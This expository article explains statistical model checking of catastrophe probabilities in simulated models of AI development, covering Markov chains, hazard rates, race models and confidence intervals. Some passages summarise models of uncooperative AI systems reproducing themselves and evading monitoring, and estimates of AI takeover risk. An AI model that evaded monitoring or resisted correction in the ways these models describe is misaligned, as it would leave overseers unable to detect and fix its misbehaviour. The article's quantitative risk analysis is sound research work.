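# Estimating and Testing Catastrophe Probabilities in Simulated Models of AI Development

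## Catastrophe as an outcome of a simulated history

A stochastic model describes a system that changes over time partly by chance. Engineers use such models for computer networks and queues, and biologists use them for chemical reactions. The development of artificial intelligence can be modeled the same way. Laboratories race, governments may or may not regulate, and some of the possible histories end in catastrophe. Once someone specifies the probability of each step, a computer can simulate the model thousands of times, and the share of simulated histories that end in catastrophe estimates the probability of catastrophe in the model.

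Statistical model checking turns this counting into a procedure with a known error rate. The user first specifies, in a formal language, what has to happen in a history for it to count. A program then simulates histories, checks each one against the specification, and reports a probability or a verdict with a limit on the chance of error. *UPPAAL-SMC* (Bulychev, David et al., 2012), a survey of the software tool of that name, describes the technique as very similar to the Monte Carlo simulation that industry already uses, except that it relies on a formal model of the system. It also notes that no finite number of simulations gives complete certainty.

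### A model with four states

A very small model can show how these simulations work. Time advances in quarters of a year, and the simulated world is always in one of four states: Racing, where laboratories compete without effective oversight; Regulated, where they continue under rules; Safe, where the danger has permanently passed; and Catastrophe. Every history begins in Racing. The table gives the probability of each move in a single quarter.

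| From | to Racing | to Regulated | to Safe | to Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.044 | 0.006 |
| Regulated | 0 | 0.948 | 0.050 | 0.002 |
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The numbers come from no data. They keep the arithmetic short, and nothing about the real world follows from them.

This kind of model is a discrete-time Markov chain. *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hérault, Lassaigne et al., 2004) defines it as a set of states plus a transition probability for every pair of states, where the probabilities leading out of each state add up to one. The next move depends only on the present state, so a history that has already spent thirty quarters in Racing has the same 0.006 transition probability as one that has just begun.

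Safe and Catastrophe are end states: a history that enters one of them never leaves. The usual technical word is "absorbing".

A run is one simulated history, from the starting state to an end state or the time horizon. The horizon is the period of simulated time within which catastrophe must occur to count. A ten-year horizon is 40 quarters. To produce a run, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each quarter. While the history is in Racing, a draw below 0.006 moves it to Catastrophe, a draw from 0.006 to 0.056 moves it to Regulated, a draw from 0.056 to 0.100 moves it to Safe, and a higher draw leaves it in Racing. Most draws change nothing, but the average run takes only about 17 draws because most histories reach an end state well before the horizon.

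The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For example, a history with two more quarters of Racing, then a move to Regulated, then a move to Safe has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.002. In this model, 820 histories reach Catastrophe within 40 quarters, 40 of them directly from Racing and 780 through Regulated. The true catastrophe probability, p, is the sum of the probabilities of these 820 histories.

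### From a sentence to a formal property

Take the sentence "catastrophe within ten years has probability under ten percent". A computer cannot check it as it stands, but it can check this:

`P<0.1 [ F<=40 catastrophe ]`

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The label `catastrophe` is true only in the Catastrophe state. `F<=40` (F for "finally" or "in the future") is true of a history if the label becomes true within 40 steps. `P<0.1` is true if the total probability of those histories is below the threshold of 0.1. The notation belongs to probabilistic temporal logic, a family of languages for making statements about time and probability together. Hérault and colleagues credit Hansson and Jonsson with the version for chains of this sort, PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic).

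Formulas of this form are routine in reliability engineering. *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking* (Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2004) tests whether a cluster of workstations has a less than 10 percent chance of dropping below its minimum quality of service within a given time. The formula is `P<0.1 ( true U<=T not minimum )`, where U means "until". Because F is shorthand for "true U", this is the same formula as the one about catastrophe, apart from the label and the time limit.

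The formalism cannot express "catastrophe" in general, so the modeler has to decide beforehand which states to label as catastrophes. The formalism also makes the starting state explicit, because the formula is true or false of a particular state. The four-state model gives a 3.39 percent probability of catastrophe over the same 40 quarters when it starts in Regulated instead of Racing.

Once the label and the horizon are fixed, every run either reaches Catastrophe by quarter 40 or does not. Bulychev and colleagues describe each run as a Bernoulli variable, which is true if the run satisfies the property and false otherwise. Simulating n runs is therefore like tossing a biased coin n times, where the coin lands on "catastrophe" with an unknown probability p. However complex the model is, the statistical analysis uses only n and the number of catastrophic runs, k. No single run can confirm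 or refute the formula. One catastrophe is compatible with a probability under ten percent, and so are several in a row, though they make it less believable.

The time limit also ensures that every simulated run can be decided. *Statistical Model Checking*, a page in the manual for the widely used model checker PRISM, explains that a program can always settle a property with a bound of ten steps within ten steps, but with an unbounded `F` there may be runs that no finite number of steps can decide. PRISM therefore cuts runs off at 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if any of them is still undecided. This error would hardly ever occur in the four-state model, where every history eventually ends, but it would in a model where a race can go on forever.

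### The exact answer

For four states nobody needs to simulate anything. One keeps track of how probable each state is, quarter by quarter. After one quarter the probabilities are simply the first row of the table above. After two, Catastrophe has collected its first 0.006, plus 0.9 × 0.006 from histories still in Racing, plus 0.05 × 0.002 from those that moved to Regulated, which makes 0.0115. Repeating the step gives:

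| Quarter | Racing | Regulated | Safe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9000 | 0.0500 | 0.0440 | 0.0060 |
| 2 | 0.8100 | 0.0924 | 0.0861 | 0.0115 |
| 20 | 0.1216 | 0.2314 | 0.5864 | 0.0607 |
| 40 | 0.0148 | 0.1076 | 0.8037 | 0.0739 |

So p is 7.39 percent, and the property holds in the model. Because nothing leaves Catastrophe, the probability of being there at quarter 40 equals the probability of having entered it by then. Younes and colleagues use the same idea more generally. They delete all moves out of the target states before computing, which turns a question about a whole history into a question about one moment.

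There is a shortcut that also shows where the risk comes from. The probability of still being in Racing after t quarters is 0.9 to the power t. The probability of being in Regulated is (0.05 / 0.048) × (0.948^t − 0.9^t). Adding these up over quarters 0 to 39 gives the average time a history spends in each state within the horizon, 9.852 quarters in Racing and 7.403 in Regulated. Multiplying each by its own quarterly risk gives

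p = 0.006 × 9.852 + 0.002 × 7.403 = 0.0591 + 0.0148 = 0.0739.

About four fifths of the risk comes from Racing.

Without a time limit, the calculation is even shorter. Let x be the probability of ever reaching Catastrophe from Regulated. Then x = 0.002 + 0.948x, so x = 0.002 / 0.052 = 0.0385. For Racing, the equation is y = 0.006 + 0.05x + 0.90y, which gives y = 0.0792, or 7.92 percent. This is half a percentage point higher than the 40-quarter result because some histories are still unresolved at quarter 40, most of them in Regulated.

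### Exact and statistical model checking

Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, divide the methods for such problems into a numerical approach, which computes the probability of the relevant histories step by step, and a statistical one, which simulates finitely many runs and infers the answer from them. The quarter-by-quarter table uses the numerical approach, also called exact model checking. This approach needs the complete list of states and transitions, and it returns a probability that is correct up to a rounding error the user chooses. Statistical model checking needs much less. Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, require only a way to generate sample histories of the system, and the set of states can be infinite.

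The exact method can run out of memory. In 2004, Younes and colleagues ran both methods inside PRISM with a limit of 700 megabytes. The exact method had to store three numbers for every state, however compactly it stored the transitions, and this limited it to 31 million states. The statistical method needed to store only the current state of the current run, and it never ran out of memory. Computers have more memory now, but the number of states grows faster than memory does. A model with twelve laboratories, each at one of ten levels of capability, has 10^12 states, and storing three eight-byte numbers for each state takes 24 terabytes. A simulation of the same model stores twelve numbers at a time. If capability or computing power is a continuous quantity, the number of states is infinite, and an exact method must first divide the quantity into steps.

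Sampling avoids this problem because the number of runs depends on p, the threshold, and how much error the user will tolerate, not on the number of states. A single run can still require more computation in a larger model if histories get longer or each step involves more actors. Hérault and colleagues measured the effect on a standard puzzle in which philosophers around a table compete for forks. They used their own sampling program and PRISM's exact method, on the same machine, to check that somebody eventually eats.

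| Philosophers | States | Sampling (seconds) | Exact, PRISM (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 770 | 35 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 4.21 × 10^9 | 125 | 12 |
| 20 | 1.77 × 10^19 | 387 | 137 |
| 25 | 1.14 × 10^24 | 531 | 2,470 |
| 30 | not built | 823 | out of memory |
| 100 | not built | 8,364 | out of memory |

The exact method is far quicker on small tables but fails on larger ones. It reached 10^24 states only because PRISM can compress a very regular model, and a model of AI development with twelve dissimilar laboratories may not compress nearly as well. Sampling times also rise with size. The accuracy settings, and therefore the number of runs, stayed the same throughout, but the runs lengthened from 20 steps to 148.

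Sampling is poorly suited to high precision. Younes and colleagues found that tightening the error limits made sampling take longer each time, while adding almost no time to the exact numerical method. But when the true probability was far from the threshold, about 400 runs were enough to answer the question about the workstation cluster at every time limit they tried. They advise trying sampling first while a model is still being developed, and saving the numerical method for cases that need very high accuracy. They also point out that sampling works just as well when waiting times have an arbitrary distribution, which would matter to a modeller who thinks that a race becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts.

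A detailed simulator can be slow enough that solving a coarser model exactly is the better choice, even when that model is large. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues, 2016) studied a drone that searches an area for objects and carries them to a depot. PRISM built an exact model with 116 million states in 488 seconds and checked each property in 298 to 813 seconds, whereas 10,000 simulated runs of the same scenario took over two weeks, or at least two minutes per run. The comparison slightly favours the exact model, which was a simplification that took its timings from small simulations of single actions, and Hoffmann and colleagues had not yet proved that its results carry over. They had also rounded the times up and down to whole numbers, so the model could only place the probability of a successful mission between 0.679 and 0.761.

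### Where the method came from

Younes and Simmons published the approach in 2002 as a form of hypothesis testing. Factories use acceptance sampling to decide whether to accept a batch after inspecting some of the items, and Younes and Simmons applied it to simulated histories. The user sets the largest acceptable probability of each kind of wrong verdict, and the program keeps simulating until the results support a verdict. Two years later, Hérault and colleagues published a method that estimates the probability instead. They saw an advantage over Younes and Simmons's method in knowing the number of runs in advance.

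Both methods assume that the user can generate new runs at will. *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2004) drops that assumption. Its algorithm works on a fixed collection of recorded histories, reports how strongly they support its verdict, and may return "don't know". Someone who receives finished runs from another team, but not the simulator, has only such a collection. Later papers extend statistical model checking from averages to quantiles (*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, 2025) and to models that contain choices (*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, 2026).

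Current tools can both estimate the probability of catastrophe and test it against a threshold. In PRISM, `P=? [ F<=40 "catastrophe" ]` returns the probability, and `P<0.1 [ F<=40 "catastrophe" ]` tests whether it is below 0.1. The user can run either query with "Verify", which uses the exact method, or "Simulate", which samples directly from the model description without building the full list of states. UPPAAL-SMC, the tool that Bulychev and colleagues survey, has an equivalent pair of queries. With time measured in quarters, `Pr[<=40](<> catastrophe)` returns an estimate, and `Pr[<=40](<> catastrophe) >= 0.1` tests whether the probability is at least 0.1, so the reassuring answer is no.

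Testing which side of a threshold the catastrophe probability p falls on often takes fewer simulation runs than estimating p precisely. If p were 1 percent, a modest number of runs would show that it is below 10 percent, but distinguishing 1 percent from 1.5 percent would take many more.

### Sampling error, parameter uncertainty and model error

An estimate from such a tool can be wrong for three largely separate reasons. Sampling error comes from using finitely many runs. Two people who each simulate the four-state model 1,000 times might easily count 66 and 82 catastrophes, when the expected number is about 74, and the gap between their percentages tends to shrink as they add runs. Parameter uncertainty is ignorance of the right values for the model's inputs. If the quarterly risk in Racing were 0.009 instead of 0.006, with the difference taken from the move to Safe, p would be 10.3 percent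 and the property would be false. A million runs with the old value would not reveal this. Model error is a wrong or incomplete structure, which changing the input values cannot fix. The four-state model has no move from Regulated back to Racing, so it cannot produce a history in which regulation collapses, whatever the probabilities of its other moves. The error rate that statistical model checking guarantees covers only sampling error.

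## Models of AI development that produce a catastrophe probability

The four-state model draws a random number in every simulated quarter. Most published models of AI development use much less randomness. Some draw their inputs at random and then run fixed equations. Others compute a fixed path for AI capability and randomize only the timing of catastrophe along it. Where randomness enters a model determines what its catastrophe percentage is a share of and whether calculating it requires simulation.

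### Fixed equations with sampled inputs

In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model of whether people will keep control of AI systems that help to build their own successors. A shorter companion page, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, presents the model as a race between two pools of AI labour. Cooperative labour makes the next generation of systems easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative labour makes it harder. Each pool produces more labour of its own kind, because systems tend to pass their behaviour on to the systems they help to build. Human labour stays constant, so its share of the total shrinks as AI labour grows.

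The second source of uncooperative labour in the model is leakage. People and cooperative systems produce some uncooperative labour by accident, for example when training has unintended effects. The model has no leakage in the other direction. People and cooperative systems also build up monitoring, which documents misbehaviour, and repair fixes the documented problems. Evasion builds up too, partly because uncooperative systems try to hide and partly because larger and more automated systems are harder to observe anyway.

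The state of the model consists of the uncooperative share of AI labour, the amount of human labour per unit of AI labour, and the stocks of documented problems, fixed problems and evasion. Time runs on the growth of AI labour and not on the calendar, so a fast takeoff and a slow one trace the same path. The central equation is

rate of change of u = 1.75 × (uncooperative fraction of new production − u),

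where u is the uncooperative share. The share drifts toward whatever fraction of new production is uncooperative, and 1.75 sets how quickly new systems replace old ones. With EleutherAI's central values, the amount of uncooperative production is

(1 − f) × (0.062c + 0.062h + u).

Here c is the cooperative share, h is human labour per unit of AI labour, and f is the fraction of misbehaviour that people have found and fixed. The two terms with 0.062 represent leakage, and the last term represents self-reproduction.

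At the start, u is 0.05, c is 0.95, h is 5 and f is 0.28. Uncooperative production is then 0.72 × 0.419, or 0.302, which is 5.1 percent of the total of 5.92, so the uncooperative share hardly changes. EleutherAI chose the leakage rate to produce this balance, assuming that today's share is roughly stable. If human labour falls to zero and everything else stays the same, 8.0 percent of new production is uncooperative and the share starts to rise. As it rises, evasion grows and monitoring catches less. The share settles at about 25 percent, where monitoring catches about a third of misbehaviour instead of half.

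This central path is deterministic, so every run gives the same curve. Its inputs are rough. For example, the starting share of 5 percent combines an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5 percent with a guess that monitoring catches half of all misbehaviour. EleutherAI based the observed rate on OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning and on Google DeepMind's audits.

Chance enters when EleutherAI replaces seven of the inputs with ranges and draws a value from each.

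| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI | 0.062 | 0.006 to 0.22 in 82% of draws, 0.22 to 0.95 in the rest |
| Leakage from people | 0.062 | 0.045 to 0.085 |
| Strength of evasion relative to monitoring | 2 | 0.73 to 5.48 |
| Reproduction of uncooperative labour relative to cooperative | 1 | 0.85 to 1.35 |
| Fraction of misbehaviour caught today | 0.5 | 0.30 to 0.90 |
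| Fraction caught in the long run | 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| AI's skill at monitoring relative to people's | 1 | 1/3 to 3 |

The draws are independent, but EleutherAI discards any combination in which the fraction caught would currently be changing by more than 10 percentage points a year. It runs each remaining combination through the same fixed equations until long after the uncooperative share has settled. A world counts as contained if its final uncooperative share is below 10 percent. EleutherAI used 260 draws for its chart of plausible futures and 900 for its analysis of warning signs, which starts from a baseline of 35 percent of sampled worlds ending well.

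The 10 percent line is a share of AI labour, which EleutherAI says it fixed "somewhat arbitrarily", and is unrelated to the 0.1 in `P<0.1`, which is a probability. A world that settles at 11 percent uncooperative labour counts as bad even if nobody in it has lost control of anything. EleutherAI kept the line low partly because the equations leave out much of what would happen if uncooperative labour became a serious rival, such as open sabotage of the cooperative pool or a large shift of resources into safety. The remaining 65 percent is therefore the proportion of sampled worlds that settle above this line, not a probability of catastrophe.

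The 35 percent also depends heavily on the range assumed for leakage from cooperative AI. When EleutherAI changed one input at a time on the central path, reducing this leakage below 0.03 kept the uncooperative share under 10 percent, as did tripling the monitoring effort or raising the repair rate sixfold. According to the table, about 37 percent of draws put leakage below 0.03. The other inputs vary too, so the match with 35 percent is partly luck, but assuming that low leakage was less likely would have produced fewer good worlds from the same equations. The section "When the inputs themselves are uncertain" covers how to interpret a share of sampled worlds.

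The classification has no time horizon either. It depends only on where a world finally settles, which some take a very long time to do. Among worlds that end above 20 percent uncooperative labour, half cross that level by the time AI labour is about ten times human labour, but the slowest quarter cross it only after AI labour has passed 200 times human labour. With a fixed horizon, such as the ten years in the four-state model, many of these slow failures would be counted as successes.

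EleutherAI also used the sampled worlds to test how well an early observation of misbehaviour predicts the outcome. When AI labour equals human labour, the share of good outcomes rises from 35 to 60 percent if the observed misbehaviour rate is at or below today's level, and falls to 29 percent if it is higher. The observation is more predictive when AI labour is five times human labour, where the shares are 79 and 22 percent. But for every good path in the sample, there is a bad path whose observed misbehaviour rate stays within two percentage points of the good path's rate indefinitely.

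### Hazard rates

In a different group of models, the catastrophe itself is random. Capability and safety follow fixed equations and determine a hazard rate at each moment, the chance per unit of time that catastrophe happens then, given that it has not happened yet.

To get from a hazard rate to a probability, cut the period into short steps of length Δ. The chance of getting through a step safely is 1 − λΔ, where λ is the hazard rate during that step. The chance of getting through all of them is the product of these terms, and as the steps become shorter the product approaches e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the whole period, ∫λ(t)dt. The probability of catastrophe is therefore

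P = 1 − e^(−H).

A constant hazard λ(t) of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard H of 0.12 and a catastrophe probability P of 11.3 percent. P is slightly less than 12 percent because a world can suffer the catastrophe only once. Someone who knows λ(t) can calculate P with one integral, without running any simulations.

The economist Li Gan used this formula in three papers in late 2026. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between the first AI that automates machine learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Computing power doubles every six months. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at a speed that depends on the computing power spent on research and on how much the current AI helps. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. The hazard rate is

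λ = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S),

where F′ is the speed at which capability rises. The term h(F) is the danger of having a system of that capability in use, so it accumulates with time. The term k(F) × F′ is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, so it accumulates with progress. Safety knowledge reduces both. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the usual pace cuts the hazard at any later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been.

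Slowing down therefore allows more safety research before each level of capability arrives, but it also means the world spends longer at that level. If there were no safety research and training posed no danger, delay would only increase the world's exposure to risk.

The main figures behind the calibration come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its worked example, the period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance might fall to around 40 percent. With three leading companies, the average risk in the example is roughly 1 percent per month. The AI Futures Project gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both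 the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

A 75 percent probability of catastrophe corresponds to an accumulated hazard of H = ln 4, or 1.386, and 40 percent corresponds to H = 0.511, so the capped regime would remove 63 percent of the accumulated hazard. The monthly figure is consistent with the 40 percent probability if it applies to each company. Three companies, each with a hazard of 1 percent a month, accumulate 0.54 over 18 months, which gives P = 42 percent. If the regime stretched the period to 30 months, each company's hazard would have to stay below about 0.57 percent a month to keep the probability under 40 percent.

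Gan scales the hazard function so that the full-speed path gives a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, then sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause lowers the probability to 40 percent. Because the 75 percent is an input, the model's full-speed result adds no support to the AI Futures Project's figure. Gan calls the baseline illustrative and states that the numbers are not estimates of catastrophe risk. The model is useful for working out what happens at other speeds if one accepts the baseline. Three racing laboratories finish in 18 months. If they instead follow the common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the catastrophe probability is 4.1 percent.

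The calibration also assumes that three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest. This makes the probability of catastrophe 29 percent over the first 15 months and, for a world that survives that long, 65 percent over the last three. Nobody has measured this pattern, and a regulator who relied on it would concentrate on the end of the period.

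Gan treats a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed as the upper end of a range and repeats the analysis with 25 percent. Removing the commercial contest between laboratories closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule when the full-speed probability is 75 percent, and 69 percent of the gap when it is 25 percent. These shares also depend on the order of the changes, with the contest removed before each laboratory is made to take account of the danger it creates for the others. The model cannot reproduce the racing speed it assumes if the full-speed probability is below about 11.8 percent.

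The other two papers use the same hazard equation. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly hazard and a limit on delay without knowing the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured in units of hazard. In one policy, the laboratory does safety research first and then follows the original development path, using the larger supply of computing power available by then. The catastrophe probability is 8 percent at the lowest productivity for which this policy can keep both promises. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. A monthly risk ceiling imposed only on the leader then lowers the leader's catastrophe probability but raises the global one, because the follower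 can catch up when capability is already high.

### Races with a chance of disaster

Researchers had been putting a probability of disaster into models of AI races for more than a decade before these papers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is a success with probability s and a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams also have a degree of enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where they do not care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

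Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains s × e × ε/µ on average. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case disaster is more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n on average. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

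Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For µ = 1.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

In this model, the risk of catastrophe is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. The model has two random steps, one when the teams receive their capabilities and one when the winner switches on its AI. Both are simple enough that an integral gives the exact probability of catastrophe.

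Later race models often made the probability of disaster an input. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated populations of 100 to about 1,000 developers who either follow safety precautions or skip them to move faster, and whose strategies spread according to how successful they are. The simulations are random, but Cimpeanu and colleagues set the probability of disaster from unsafe development by hand, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and report the proportion of developers who act unsafely. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the prize is within reach, then at disaster probabilities between 33 and 78 percent the group would be better off with safe development, yet unsafe development takes over when everyone competes with everyone else. It spreads much less in networks where a few developers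 have many more connections than the rest.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models AI development as a game between two states. It takes the level of catastrophic risk as an input, so readers need an estimate from another source. It identifies which outcomes are stable for each combination of that risk and the capability gap between the states. When the states are nearly equal in capability and fear being overtaken more than they fear catastrophe, the only stable outcome is a race.

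*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) combines a race with a hazard rate. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while a safety threshold rises at a constant speed, slower than full racing. The hazard is positive only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Both firms race if the hazard is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium because at least one firm would gain by departing from it, and the firms hold each other back out of self-interest.

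At intermediate hazards, both racing and restraint are equilibria. With the same inputs, the long-run probability of disaster is one if firms start at the threshold and race forever, because the hazard never goes away, and zero if they advance exactly along the threshold. The model therefore yields a single probability only after someone chooses which equilibrium the firms will play. Fudenberg and Koh instead derive bounds on the probability of disaster by any given date that hold for every equilibrium in a broad class.

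### Histories in which every step is random

The hazard formula gives the catastrophe probability from one integral because the path of development is fixed in advance. Real development could depend on a breakthrough, an accident or an election, so the accumulated hazard would differ between histories, and putting its average into the formula would give the wrong probability. Suppose half of all histories carry no hazard and the other half carry an accumulated hazard of 2 × ln 4. The average is ln 4, for which the formula gives 75 percent. But the first half never ends in catastrophe and the second half does with probability 1 − 1/16, so the true probability is 46.9 percent. When there are millions of possible histories and no short list of states to compute from, the practical method is to simulate histories and count how many end in catastrophe.

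Statistical model checking was designed to estimate and test probabilities in simulated models, and engineers already use it on other random systems. For example, *Toward Verifiable Real-Time Obstacle Motion Prediction for Dynamic Collision Avoidance* (2018) uses it to limit how often a collision-avoidance system mispredicts an obstacle's movement.

Among the AI models above, an exploratory variant of EleutherAI's comes closest to fully random histories, because it lets leakage and self-reproduction fluctuate during a run. Without these fluctuations, 35 percent of worlds stay below the 10 percent line. Moderate fluctuations lower that share to 29 percent, or to 25 percent if extreme values are more common. Large fluctuations lower it to 27 percent, or to 20 percent if extreme values are more common. Fluctuations do harm on balance because a bad period can push a world over the line permanently,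 while a good one adds little lasting safety.

These percentages mix two sources of chance, since each run also starts with its own draw of the seven inputs. For statistical model checking, one would normally fix the inputs and let only the events within a run vary. A user could then test a property such as

`P<0.1 [ F<=T share>0.1 ]`,

where T is the time horizon. The 0.1 inside the brackets is EleutherAI's line on the share of labour, and the 0.1 outside is the threshold on the probability of ever crossing it. Changing the first redefines the event, while changing the second only alters how much risk of that event the user will accept.

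Some models in neighbouring fields do generate random histories that can end in catastrophe. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) follows a deployed AI agent through states such as compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic, and defines the probability that catastrophe occurs by a chosen time. Its structure is close to that of the four-state model, except that transitions can happen at any moment instead of once a quarter. It models the failure of a single deployed system, so it doesn't include competition between laboratories or government regulation. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes a reliability engineering method for simulating a process that moves between working and failed states, and for changing the transition probabilities when AI takes over one part of the process.

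*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on how much evidence it takes to certify an AI agent's risk over a sequence of steps, cites an overview of statistical model checking. Nobody seems to have applied the method to a model of AI development as a whole. Searches of the preprint server arXiv in early December 2026 found no such study, though they would have missed work that appeared only on blogs or forums.

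Justifying a probability for every transition between states is harder than coding the four-state model, which would fit into a PRISM file of about a dozen lines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which scores the pathways by which AI could cause a civilizational catastrophe, acknowledges that its scores do not translate into a probability. Translating them would require an explicit probabilistic model and evidence to support it.

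## Confidence intervals and the number of runs they need

Suppose someone simulates the four-state model 1,000 times over the ten-year horizon and counts 74 catastrophes. The obvious estimate of p is the share of runs that ended in catastrophe, p̂ = k/n ("p-hat"), which is 7.4 percent here. This happens to be very close to the exact value of 7.39 percent. If the model were too large for exact calculation, the person running it would not know how close the estimate was. They would need a range of values for p that fits the count, and a procedure that produces such ranges with a known error rate.

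The count k varies from one experiment to the next. If the runs are independent and each ends in catastrophe with probability p, then k follows the binomial distribution:

P(k catastrophes) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs are the catastrophic ones. The share k/n is correct on average, and its typical distance from p, the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the four-state model and 1,000 runs this is 0.83 percentage points. The practical difficulty is that the formula contains p, the number one is trying to find, and the methods below deal with this in different ways.

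### What a confidence level promises

A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain p in at least 95 percent of cases when the whole experiment is repeated many times. The actual percentage is the procedure's coverage. With 1,000 runs of the four-state model, the Wilson interval, a common choice, contains the true value of 7.39 percent whenever 58 to 90 runs end in catastrophe, which happens in about 95 percent of experiments.

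An unlucky count of 57 gives an interval from 4.4 to 7.3 percent, which lies entirely below p. Someone who had only those 1,000 runs could not tell that the interval had missed p.

The 95 percent therefore describes the procedure, not any one interval it produces. Because p is a fixed property of the model, a finished interval either contains it or does not. Giving a probability that p lies in that interval requires a prior, an assumption about which values of p were plausible before the simulation.

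Coverage also depends on p. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that many popular procedures reach 95 percent coverage only on average over all values of p, and fall short for some of them. It calls a procedure sound only if its coverage is at least the stated level for every p. Average coverage is not enough when estimating a catastrophe probability, because the shortfalls tend to be worst when p is close to 0 or 1.

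### Five ways to get from a count to an interval

The table shows the 95 percent intervals that the main methods give for 74 catastrophes in 1,000 runs. The Bayesian method appears twice, once for each of two common priors.

| Method | Interval for p | Coverage at least 95% for every p? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation (Wald) | 5.78% to 9.02% | No |
| Wilson | 5.94% to 9.19% | No |
| Clopper-Pearson | 5.85% to 9.20% | Yes |
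| Hoeffding (Okamoto) | 3.11% to 11.69% | Yes |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 5.94% to 9.19% | No |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 5.90% to 9.15% | No |

All but one of these intervals exclude the 10 percent threshold. The Hoeffding interval includes it, although the runs are the same.

**The normal approximation** is the textbook method, also known as the Wald interval. It treats the bell curve as a good enough stand-in for the binomial distribution and puts p̂ into the standard error in place of p:

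p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p̂ = 0.074 and n = 1,000, the part after the ± is 1.96 × 0.00828, or 1.62 percentage points.

The substitution works poorly when catastrophes are few. If there are none, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, so the interval is the single point 0. With 20 runs of the four-state model, 21.5 percent of experiments contain no catastrophe, and their intervals therefore exclude the true probability. Coverage is about 78 percent with 20 runs and about 94 percent with 1,000.

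More runs do not always improve coverage, though. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when p is 0.005, the coverage of the 95 percent Wald interval rises to 94.5 percent at 591 runs and then drops to 79.2 percent at 592. This happens because k must be a whole number. When an experiment has exactly one catastrophe, the upper end of the interval is 0.5006 percent at 591 runs, just above p, and 0.4997 percent at 592, just below it. About 15 percent of experiments have exactly one catastrophe, so coverage falls by about 15 percentage points. Textbooks usually set conditions for using the method, such as np and n(1 − p) both being at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues found these conditions unreliable. With p = 0.5 and 40 runs, both quantities are 20, yet coverage is only 91.9 percent.

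**The Wilson interval** keeps the bell curve but does not substitute p̂ for p in the standard error. For each candidate value of p, it computes the standard error which that value would imply, and keeps the candidate if the observed share lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

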